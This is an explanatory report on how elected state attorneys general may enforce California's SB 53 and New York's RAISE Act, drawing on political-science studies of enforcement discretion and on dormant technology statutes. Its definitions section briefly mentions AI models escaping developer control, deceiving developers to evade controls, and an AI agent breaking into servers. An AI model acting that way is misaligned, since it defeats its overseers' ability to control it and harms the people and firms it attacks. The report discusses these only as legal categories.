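# Political discretion of elected attorneys general in enforcing frontier AI safety laws

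## The two laws and the officials who enforce them

Frontier AI safety laws are state statutes that require companies training the largest artificial intelligence models to publish how they guard against catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. California enacted the first in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, little more than a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, as PYMNTS noted in *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. Only the state's attorney general can bring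 civil enforcement under that law, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

In most states, voters elect the attorney general, who is the state's chief legal officer. (The president appoints the US attorney general, who heads the federal Justice Department.) Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, only the state attorney general can ask a court to make a company pay for a breach. Whether a company ever pays therefore depends on enforcement discretion, the power to decide whether, when, against whom and under which law to bring a case.

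New York governors often approve a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon revise it through a "chapter amendment". Hochul signed the RAISE Act's amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with a new one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and much of which closely tracks SB 53. California also enacted SB 813, on independent verification of AI systems, in 2026. The act creates a new chapter of the Government Code, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records, and leaves SB 53's penalty clause unchanged. The verification scheme is voluntary, according to the office of California state senator Jerry McNerney.

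### What the companies must do

Both statutes define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the heavier duties fall on this smaller group. New York's act adds a territorial test, covering only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

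Both laws address "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate publishes the codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the amending bill, which contains the full definition. New York's definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. California's definition is similar.

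Four duties follow in each state.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) from theft, and how it handles risks from its own internal use of the model. The legislature specified the topics but let each company decide what its framework says about them. A developer can set its own danger thresholds, and it can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days.

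Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only include basic information such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that laboratories commonly issue with a model, is acceptable if it contains the required information.

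Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Large developers must also send the agency summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not misstate its compliance with its own framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

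| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Agency receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
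| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| First public-safety report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and did a few million dollars of damage without hurting anyone, its developer would not have to report the break-in unless the model had also deceived the developer in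 that way. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) called this a high bar, and Newsom's order of September 2026 asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The narrow definition matters less for the other duties, because a company whose agent caused an unreportable break-in may still have broken a promise in its published framework.

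### Who can sue, and for what

Under SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, a large frontier developer is liable for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. The penalty is recovered in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". New York's penalty section lists the same four kinds of breach and provides that the attorney general "may" sue.

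The penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that hides a critical incident breaks the law but owes no penalty under it. The clauses don't define "violation," so an attorney general would have to argue whether a developer that ignored its framework for six months committed one violation or many. Both clauses provide only for monetary penalties, with no mention of an injunction, a court order that could stop a release or force a company to adopt a safeguard. Even a $3 million penalty is only 0.6% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

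Nobody else can enforce either law if the attorney general does not. The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action, which would let an injured person or an advocacy group sue over a breach, and SB 53 gives none either. There is also no practical way to force the attorney general to act. Courts will order an official to perform a duty that leaves no room for judgement, such as accepting a properly completed filing, but they do not ordinarily order a prosecutor to file a lawsuit. California's constitution requires its attorney general to see that state laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", but this general duty does not require the office to bring any particular case.

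One reason legislators route claims through a single office is that private rights of action attract lawyers who threaten many companies in the hope of quick settlements. California changed another of its laws in 2026 for this reason. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* reports that SB 690 left only the attorney general able to bring one type of claim over website tracking, after plaintiffs had filed thousands of digital wiretapping suits. The drawback is that enforcement then depends on one official's priorities.

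### Whistleblowers and agencies

Employees can give the attorney general evidence, and SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose a serious danger to the attorney general, among others. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, once the employee shows that retaliation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did, and the court may award legal fees. But the suit covers only the retaliation and cannot result in a penalty for the safety failure that the employee reported.

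California's act protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a problem may not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blamed late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The expert panel that reported to Newsom in November 2026 recommended adding contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so workers in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, which does cover former employees and some independent contractors.

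The agencies that receive incident reports have little power to punish. California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly responds to disasters, must run a reporting channel for developers and the public. It must review developers' reports and may review the public's. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets the office pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but that section does not require it to tell the attorney general. New York's law goes a little further by requiring the new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to consider sending reports to the attorney general. The New York office can also impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a large developer that fails to file or correct a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. The attorney general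 still handles failures to report an incident and breaches of a safety framework.

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the annual summaries will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. An outsider may never learn that a company reported an incident, or that the attorney general saw the report and chose not to act. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

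*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the law chiefly as a means of gathering evidence, with the state trusting companies to design their own safeguards and giving public bodies some means of checking. The report lists how detailed companies' frameworks should be among the questions California still has to settle. The answer will strongly affect what an attorney general can prove. Investigators can compare a company's conduct with a framework that names a test and a threshold, but a commitment to "appropriate" testing leaves them little to enforce.

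These rules may soon change. The November panel also proposed cutting California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and letting state officials order an emergency shutdown. Newsom's administration has drafted a bill, and he wants legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

### From complaint to court

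A case usually begins with a complaint to the attorney general from an employee, a rival company, an advocacy group or an agency, but it can also begin when staff read about an incident in the press. A complaint has no legal force, and the office need not answer it. The public learns of a complaint mainly when the sender publishes it.

If staff think the matter is worth pursuing, they open an inquiry, typically with letters and voluntary interviews. Attorneys general normally keep inquiries confidential, but they may announce one, which puts pressure on a company long before anyone has proved anything. The office can then issue an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, before it files any lawsuit. This is probably the decisive tool in a frontier AI case, since the company has the unredacted framework and the internal test results. Subpoenas also generally stay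 private unless the company or the attorney general discloses them or a dispute over compliance reaches a court.

The inquiry ends when the office sues, settles or drops the matter. A court complaint is normally public. Attorneys general usually publish settlements, often filing the complaint and the agreed judgment on the same day. They generally do not announce that they have dropped a matter.

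As a result, when a statute has no publicly known enforcement, outsiders can't tell whether nobody has ever tried to use it or whether it has led to several private inquiries and quiet changes at the companies.

### Other laws for the same conduct

An attorney general can act against an AI developer under laws other than the AI statute. The RAISE Act expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws, and in both states those laws are older and broader.

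California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under the word "unlawful", conduct that breaks another law can also count as unfair competition. The usual test for a "fraudulent" practice is whether it was likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to. Courts can issue injunctions, order a company to return money and, when a public prosecutor sues, impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under the law, as can private plaintiffs who have lost money or property.

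The $2,500 penalty is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but one case can involve a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 deceptive communications. The attorney general had brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law and its companion ban on false advertising.

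New York's nearest equivalent is section 63(12) of its Executive Law, which lets the attorney general sue a business for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality and seek an injunction and the return of money.

Public nuisance is conduct that harms or endangers a community at large, such as blocking a highway or polluting a river. A court can order whoever is responsible to stop or to repair the damage. States have extended the idea to products such as tobacco and opioids, with mixed results. Oklahoma's attorney general won a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, but the state's supreme court threw it out in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

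Attorneys general exercise discretion in choosing among these laws, because the choice determines what the state must prove and what it can win. If a company falsely tells the public it has applied a safeguard, the attorney general could sue under SB 53, which specifically prohibits such statements. But the company could respond that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation. Under the Unfair Competition Law, good faith would be a much weaker defense, and a judge could order the company to change its conduct, but the attorney general would be applying a general standard to a technology that few judges have dealt with. A nuisance claim could address harm to people who never used the product, but an appeals court might decide that the doctrine does not cover such harm. The attorney general can also bring several claims in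 one suit. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, an early indication of how one office chooses among these laws.

### An elected lawyer, with other work to do

Voters choose the attorney general in California, New York and Illinois, as they do in most states. The governor appoints the attorney general in New Jersey, the legislature elects one in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses one in Tennessee. California and New York elect their attorneys general to four-year terms at the same time as their governors, so both offices were on the ballot in November 2026. California limits its attorneys general to two terms, while New York sets no limit. In California, the governor fills vacancies. Bonta first took office this way in 2021, when Newsom appointed him after Xavier Becerra, now the governor-elect, left to join President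 Biden's cabinet. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has served since 2019.

Voters elect the attorneys general in these states, so the governor who signed an AI law cannot order them to enforce it or dismiss them for neglecting it. A regulator supervises one industry continuously, usually with specialist staff, and can write rules, inspect companies and often license them. New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks this way, and its new AI office may adopt regulations under the RAISE Act. An attorney general does not supervise frontier developers continuously and generally gets involved after something has gone wrong.

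The office also defends the state against lawsuits, advises state agencies, handles criminal appeals, and polices charities, monopolies and consumer fraud. Investigating a possible breach of an AI safety framework competes with this work for lawyers' time.

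## What studies find about elections, party and ambition

An attorney general's office can pursue only some of the cases it might bring, and political scientists have studied how it chooses. SB 53 is too new to have produced data, so the evidence comes from older consumer, antitrust and environmental litigation. Most of it concerns multistate suits, in which several states sue one defendant over the same conduct.

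A few offices usually do most of the work in a multistate suit. In *The Politics of Consumer Protection*, Provost (2006) describes one state or a small group running the early investigation before other states file in their own courts, help with the remaining work and share the settlement money. Most defendants settle quickly. Some ask for all or most states to sign, to avoid later suits by other states.

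### Who joins a case

Colin Provost, a political scientist at University College London, has spent two decades modelling these decisions. He began with *State Attorneys General, Entrepreneurship, and Consumer Protection in the New Federalism* (2003), which examined seven high-profile multistate actions from 1996 to 1998. He analysed the choice to join with a probit model, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no choice. The ideology of a state's citizens and the institutional structure of the attorney general's office had the strongest effects. For the 2006 article, he compared how often each state took part in all multistate consumer-protection settlements between 1989 and 1998. Voters' ideology and the state's socioeconomic character helped explain the differences.

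*An Integrated Model of U.S. State Attorney General Behavior in Multi-State Litigation* (2010) uses his largest dataset, which records whether each state joined each of 172 suits filed and settled between 1989 and 2002, roughly 8,600 decisions. Attorneys general were more likely to join when consumer interests in their state were strong, when the company's infraction was severe and when the settlement was expected to be large.

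In the law review article *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization*, Lemos and Young (2018) report Provost's finding that an attorney general's party had no significant effect on the probability of joining a consumer case. The number of consumer groups in the state did have a significant effect. Voters' ideology mattered only when the defendant was a Fortune 500 company, a category that includes Google and Meta.

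In *Antitrust Law and Distributive Politics in the American States* (2014), Provost found that attorneys general generally followed their constituents' ideology in antitrust cases. But those from conservative states were more likely to depart from it when the defendant was large and wealthy and there was a good chance of a payout.

These results have a serious limitation as evidence about enforcement discretion. A list of 172 suits shows which states stayed out of cases that others brought, but it omits cases that no state brought. The public database kept by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) has the same gap, because it records multistate consumer settlements.

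Joining a multistate case also takes much less effort than starting one. If a company is already settling with thirty states, a thirty-first can sign late, do little work and collect a share. Under SB 53 there is no multistate case to join, so California's attorney general has to do the whole investigation himself or leave it undone. Provost's 2014 study is more relevant here than his earlier ones because it examined decisions to start cases as well as join them, though only in antitrust.

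Taken at face value, the findings imply that a breach of SB 53 is an unattractive case for an attorney general. The penalties are small, and if a developer skips a test that its own framework promised and nothing goes wrong, the infraction will look minor and no consumer will have lost money. The presence of organised groups is the factor most likely to make such a case more attractive. AI safety organisations can compare a company's framework with its system card and send the attorney general a complaint, much as consumer groups do with misleading advertisements.

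### Running for something else

A standing joke has it that "AG" is short for "aspiring governor". Devins and Prakash (2015), in *Fifty States, Fifty Attorneys General, and Fifty Approaches to the Duty to Defend*, collected the figures behind it. About 21.5% of state attorneys general run for governor and around 10% for Congress. Elected ones are about twice as likely as appointed ones to seek higher office:

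| | Elected | Appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Seek any higher office | 37% | 19% |
| Run for governor | 26% | 13.4% |
| Run for US Senate | 9.3% | 4.7% |

The gap between elected and appointed attorneys general doesn't prove that elections make officeholders ambitious. Lawyers who already want a political career may be drawn to states where they can run for the job, and an appointee who wants to be governor may have to wait for the governor who appointed them to leave. Also, 63% of elected attorneys general never seek higher office.

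Attorneys general in New York and California, the two states that matter most here, are among the most likely to seek higher office. In New York, Eliot Spitzer and Andrew Cuomo both went on to become governor. In California, Jerry Brown became governor, Kamala Harris went to the US Senate, and Xavier Becerra is now governor-elect.

Provost (2010), in *When is AG Short for Aspiring Governor?*, found that attorneys general who were active in multistate litigation were also likely to run for higher office. It is hard to tell which causes which. Some officials may sue because they plan to run, while others may become viable candidates because of a famous lawsuit. Provost also found that attorneys general start out with differing levels of ambition, which is consistent with both explanations. Devins and Prakash favour the first explanation and describe high-visibility suits as a way for attorneys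 general to expand their base.

Attorneys general's incentives may be changing. The Associated Press reported in *They're a path to becoming governor, but attorney general jobs are now a destination, too* (2024) that some politicians now want the post for its own sake. Someone who wants to keep the job still needs voters' support but doesn't need to be known outside the state.

An ambitious attorney general wants a defendant people recognise and a harm they can grasp in one sentence. A frontier AI case easily provides a recognisable defendant, but a company's breach of one section of its own safety framework is hard to explain to voters as a harm. Ambitious officials are therefore likely to handle technical breaches through letters and private talks, prefer AI cases with identifiable victims, and sue over catastrophic risk mainly after an incident has made the news. When they do sue, they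 are likely to rely on broad consumer law, which makes for a simpler story than SB 53.

Novelty could change this. The first official to sue under the country's first frontier AI law would get national coverage even without a victim to appear at the press conference, but later filers would not have that advantage.

### Party, and the president's party

Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, wrote *Federalism on Trial* (2015), a book on attorneys general as national policymakers. In a short piece from Trump's first year as president, Nolette distinguished between their work contesting or defending a president's policies and their work challenging corporate practices. Party affects the two kinds of work very differently.

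Party explains almost all of the pattern in multistate suits against the federal government. During Trump's first term, Nolette counted 155 Democratic suits and 4 Republican ones, according to Cronkite News (2025). Under Biden, there were 8 Democratic suits and 122 Republican ones. Farnsworth and Linford, who also use Nolette's database, find that Trump's first term drew more such suits than any other administration since 1980. Suits are accumulating faster in his second term. States jointly sued nearly 100 times between January 2025 and May 2026, Bloomberg Government (2026) reported, while the hundredth suit of the first term came early in its fourth year. The Progressive State Leaders Committee, an advocacy group, separately counted California in 47 of 63 cases by November 2025, more than any other state.

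This split is fairly recent. In the 1980s the political scientist Thomas Morris found states on opposite sides in only 2% of the cases argued before the Supreme Court. Lemos and Quinn, in the *New York University Law Review*, examined the briefs that states filed as outside parties in Supreme Court cases from the 1979 to 2013 terms. They compared the party mix of each coalition with what a random draw from the attorneys general then in office would have produced. A simple head count would treat a brief signed by twenty Democrats and five Republicans the same whether twenty or forty-five Democrats were in office. States agreed far more often than they disagreed, and partisan clustering appeared only in the later years, mostly in cases where states had lined up on both sides. Nolette studied 1993 to 2013 and found that in 35% of the cases in the last four years of that period, states either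 opposed each other or wrote briefs together with a strong partisan slant.

Suits against companies have stayed largely bipartisan. Nolette's explanation, which Lemos and Young repeat, is that once a big company is paying a large group of states, an attorney general who stays out gains little and gets none of the money. The bipartisanship therefore may not mean that consumer protection is less political. Work on AI has so far been bipartisan too. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*, a law firm's review (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026), describes attorneys general of both parties working on gaps in AI regulation during 2025, while challenges to the administration tended to split by party.

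A suit against a frontier developer is formally a corporate case, so party alone should have little influence on whether an attorney general brings it. This will be hard to check, since the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are all Democrats and no Republican has a frontier AI law to enforce. Federal involvement can make party matter more, however. The US Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. If it challenges SB 53 or takes a company's side in court, a dispute about safety paperwork becomes a dispute with Trump, which gives a Democratic attorney general a strong partisan reason to fight. Party is therefore a much better predictor of vigorous defence of these laws than of their enforcement. Defence may even reduce enforcement, because lawyers suing the administration have less time to read safety frameworks.

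### Election years

Attorneys general have considerable control over when they file cases and announce settlements, so they could time these actions around elections. *Antitrust Enforcement by State Attorneys General*, a study in *Business and Politics* of all state antitrust actions from 1990 to 2008, provides the main evidence. Enforcement appeared to follow electoral cycles, and the strength of the pattern depended on each state's institutional constraints.

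This evidence covers only antitrust, in a period that ended before large amounts of party money entered these races. A cycle in the number of actions also doesn't show whether officials bring weak cases early, hold strong ones back or announce finished work at a convenient time. This mechanism has the least research behind it of the four.

California and New York both elected attorneys general on 3 November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the RAISE Act takes effect. If elections drive the timing of enforcement, Bonta's office should have taken its visible AI actions before that day. Both states next hold a regular election for the post in 2030, so there should be few such actions in 2027 and 2028, the first two years of New York's law. Frontier AI cases fit this calendar badly, since investigating model weights and internal test logs could take longer than a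 campaign. An announced inquiry or a public letter is quicker and would be more likely in an election year.

A suit filed within weeks after the vote would count against this simple version. An official who fears a rich defendant's campaign spending might wait until the polls close, but that explanation needs separate evidence of the fear. Without it, the theory could fit a filing either before or after an election, so the timing of a suit would not support it.

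### Money and access

Republican attorneys general founded the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA) in 1999, partly to oppose what they called government lawsuit abuse after the states sued tobacco companies. Democrats formed the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA) soon afterwards. Both collect money from companies, law firms and trade groups and spend it on elections. RAGA raised $470,000 in 2002 and $16 million in 2014, according to Lemos and Young. Until 2017 the two associations had an informal agreement not to target seats held by the other party's incumbents. They dropped it that year and together spent about $10 million on a single race.

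The best account of what donors get for their money is journalism. Lipton (2014), part of a Pulitzer Prize-winning *New York Times* series, drew on more than 6,000 emails obtained under open-records laws, dozens of interviews and visits to several conferences. RAGA charged $125,000 to join its most exclusive club. The US Chamber of Commerce, its biggest donor, had given it $2.2 million that year. Large donors could secure a seat on a conference panel or address a group of attorneys general.

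Lipton's leading example is Chris Koster, then Missouri's Democratic attorney general. At a DAGA gathering in Santa Monica in 2013, a lawyer for the maker of 5-Hour Energy, a caffeinated drink, told Koster that Missouri was among the more than 30 states investigating the drink's advertising. Her firm, Dickstein Shapiro, had courted him with dinners and campaign contributions. Koster said he hadn't known about the investigation, phoned his office, and by the end of the weekend had ordered his staff to withdraw. Missouri also settled separately with Pfizer, another Dickstein client, for $750,000, at least $350,000 less than it would have received alongside the other states.

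Koster denied that lobbying had influenced him. He said that a staff lawyer had missed the deadline for joining the Pfizer case and that his office had won $26 million from the company in six others. Tom Miller of Iowa, then the country's longest-serving state attorney general, said no fixer could get results regardless of the merits. James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine who had called the lobbying "unseemly" in Lipton's article, later argued that such episodes made up at most 5% of the offices' work. Lipton replied that it was the 5% that mattered. The emails can't settle the question, because they show who met whom and what happened next but not why the officials acted. No one has counted the comparable cases in which a donor asked for help and got none.

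Investigations can also influence political donations. Executives of the company that distributes 5-Hour Energy gave more than $280,000 to attorneys general's political funds after the investigation began, and the company compared the requests for contributions to demands for "ransom".

The investigation continued after Koster pulled Missouri out, and three states sued the company in July 2014. An inquiry under SB 53 would have ended when the attorney general withdrew.

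Access to an attorney general should matter most in cases the public isn't watching. Dickstein told a prospective client that the interest of an attorney general's inner circle in an issue could depend on media scrutiny, requests from advocacy groups, inquiries from legislators, "political benefit or detriment" and pitches from trusted law firms. A technical breach with no victims attracts little media scrutiny, so the lawyers' pitch carries more weight. Industry influence in a frontier AI case would therefore most likely lead to an inquiry that never becomes public or a settlement with mild terms, and rarely to an openly abandoned lawsuit. A serious incident should weaken that influence, because quietly dropping a case that reporters are following hurts an attorney general more than any one donor can help.

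AI companies and their investors spent heavily on politics in 2026, and campaign filings will show which candidates and associations they paid. The other half of Lipton's evidence will be harder to get because incident reports stay confidential in both states, so a reporter could find a donation without learning that there had been anything to investigate.

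## Texas's biometric privacy law and other technology statutes left unused

Provost's data leave out the laws that attorneys general never use. Evidence on those comes from dormant statutes, which have been in force for years without any publicly known enforcement. One well-documented example is a Texas law on biometric identifiers, which are physical measurements, such as fingerprints and face geometry, that can identify a person. No attorney general brought a public case under it for more than twenty years, and the first such case ended in a $1.4 billion settlement.

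### Twenty years without a case

The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to collection and use of biometric identifiers* took effect on 1 September 2001. It required a business to inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose. Only the attorney general could sue to recover the penalty, which was up to $25,000 per violation. Some accounts, including The Record's *A long-dormant Texas privacy law is finally being put to use*, date the law to 2009, but that is when it moved to its present place in the state's code. Texas had its law seven years before Illinois passed a much better-known one.

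The bill met almost no resistance. In the House Research Organization's *Regulating the collection and use of biometric identifiers* (2001), an analysis for legislators, supporters mostly warned of future harm. They expected biometric identifiers to become a standard way to complete transactions within a few years, and they worried that companies could then track people's preferences and movements. The only witness, from the computer maker Compaq, spoke in favour. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 77th Regular Session* (2001) listed the attorney general's office as its source and forecast no significant cost to the state, which suggests that nobody planned to hire staff to enforce the law.

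John Cornyn, Greg Abbott and, from 2015, Ken Paxton each served as attorney general while the law went unused. All three were Republicans, and Cornyn later became a US senator and Abbott became governor, so neither party nor ambition alone can explain the timing of the first case.

Texas had conduct to investigate for much of that time. In 2011 Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions in the state, a feature that used facial recognition to suggest names for people in users' photos. The feature was a visible part of one of the world's most popular websites, but Texas did not sue over it for more than a decade.

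### Why Texas sued in 2022

In Illinois, people can themselves sue a company that misuses their biometric data, for $1,000 per violation or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly. Facebook users sued under the Illinois law in 2015, and the company eventually agreed to pay $650 million. It announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its facial recognition system. Paxton sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, on 14 February 2022 under Texas's biometric law and its general ban on deceptive trade practices.

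The Illinois case gave Texas evidence as well as a precedent for payment. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's First Amended Petition*, filed three months into the Texas case, quoted from the Illinois plaintiffs' court record, using material that private lawyers had spent years obtaining. One passage concerned Facebook's knowledge that the term "biometric data" "tends to scare people off". In another, Facebook argued that it would be "impossible" to notify everyone, or get their consent, before the software processed their faces.

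Texas could also ask for far more money. According to the petition, about 20.5 million Texans had Facebook accounts. One violation per account, at $25,000 each, would come to more than $500 billion. No court was likely to award that much, but the figure gave the state a strong position in settlement talks.

The timing looked political. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Facebook's parent company* (2022) reported that Paxton filed the suit on the first day of early voting, two weeks before the Republican primary. He announced it in Marshall, a town in the congressional district of Louie Gohmert, a primary challenger he was running attack ads against. Paxton was trying to avoid a runoff while under indictment for securities fraud, and the FBI was investigating bribery allegations made by his former deputies. KUT's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Facebook* (2022)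 reported that when asked whether Gohmert had anything to do with the choice of town, Paxton said, "Zero. This has been planned for a long time." He added, correctly, that plaintiffs file many technology lawsuits in Marshall.

The election plausibly explains why Paxton filed on that day and in that town. Facebook had already switched the feature off, so waiting another month would probably have done Texas little harm. But the election is a weak explanation for why he sued that year, because the state had elected an attorney general every four years since 2002 without anyone using the law. The Illinois settlement is a better explanation, though public attention probably helped too. Paxton had sued Google the month before, and the Tribune described the Meta case as the latest in a string of official actions amid a conservative backlash against large technology companies. By 2022 the case also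 had the severe infraction and large expected payout that, in Provost's studies, drew attorneys general into cases.

Paxton used the law again that October to sue Google, less than three weeks before the general election. Two filings are too few to establish a pattern, but both are consistent with timing cases to appeal to voters.

Meta fought the case for more than two years. In January 2024 a state appeals court refused to block an order requiring Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to testify (Insurance Journal, 2024). *Texas Supreme Court Abates Meta Lawsuit in Light of Tentative Settlement* (Casady, 2024) reports that the two sides reached a tentative settlement after a mediation on 30 May, shortly before the trial date. On 30 July Paxton announced that Meta would pay $1.4 billion over five years, which his office called the largest settlement ever won by a single state. Two private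 law firms had worked on the case alongside his staff.

The settlement's other terms were milder. According to the digital-rights group EFF, it lets Meta ask the state to approve future biometric projects in advance, and it doesn't require the company to destroy AI models trained on Texans' faces, which the state had originally sought. EFF argued that people should be able to sue for themselves because state regulators sometimes lack the resources or the will to enforce the law. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have given people that right, but the current statute does not.

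### California's bot law

California's SB 1001, in force since 1 July 2019, bans using a bot, an automated online account, to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Unlike the Texas law, it names no enforcer and sets no penalty of its own. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) expected the attorney general, perhaps along with district and city attorneys, to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, and thought private plaintiffs might try as well. It also noted that SB 1001 requires proof of intent to deceive, which makes a case harder to win.

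A web search found no public enforcement action under SB 1001. This suggests that no attorney general has brought a prominent case, since the office would normally have issued a press release. The search may have missed a warning letter, a confidential inquiry, a case brought by a local prosecutor, or a bot claim within a longer complaint. Searching court dockets and the attorney general's press archive could uncover some of these, but not any that stayed private.

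Assembly Member Lori Wilson saw a gap and introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which proposed to name the attorney general and local prosecutors as enforcers and set a penalty of $1,000 per violation.

### Two laws that attorneys general did use

A law can be put to use even when only the attorney general can enforce it. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, which gives people rights over the personal data that companies hold, took effect on 1 July 2024, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Paxton announced a new unit to enforce the state's privacy laws shortly before that date, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. He filed the first suit under the act in January 2025, against the insurer Allstate. The Texas Attorney General later reported that the unit had investigated more than 200 companies in a year.

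The same official had left the biometric law unused for his first seven years in office. He now had lawyers assigned to the subject, but he had also just settled with Meta in principle when he announced the unit, so he knew how much such cases could bring in. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the added staff from that of the settlement.

California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020, and at first the attorney general handled nearly all public enforcement. The first public settlement came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. Before then, the office had been sending companies notices to fix violations, and it published anonymised summaries of some of these cases. Without those summaries, outsiders might have thought the law was not being enforced, even though companies were changing their practices because of it.

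It is hard to tell from these examples how long a law can go unenforced before the delay should cause concern. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both too new to call dormant. SB 53 had been in force for less than eleven months when Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

### How the frontier AI laws compare

The Texas and California laws had several weaknesses in common, and the frontier AI laws share some of them.

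| | Texas biometric law before 2022 | California bot law | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Not specified | Attorney general |
| Typical harm | Loss of privacy that few people notice | Deception that victims may never discover | Risk of a future catastrophe |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $25,000 | None of its own | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
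| Dedicated staff | No sign of any | None provided for | Agencies that receive reports but can't sue for these penalties |
| Likely sources of complaints | Users who notice | Users who notice | Employees, advocacy groups and the companies' own incident reports |

The ban on private suits may matter more for frontier AI than it did for biometrics. Texas could draw on the litigation in Illinois, where private lawyers had gathered evidence and shown that Facebook would pay. The frontier AI laws don't let private lawyers in any state do the same. Someone injured by an AI system could sue for negligence and obtain internal safety records that way, but only after the injury.

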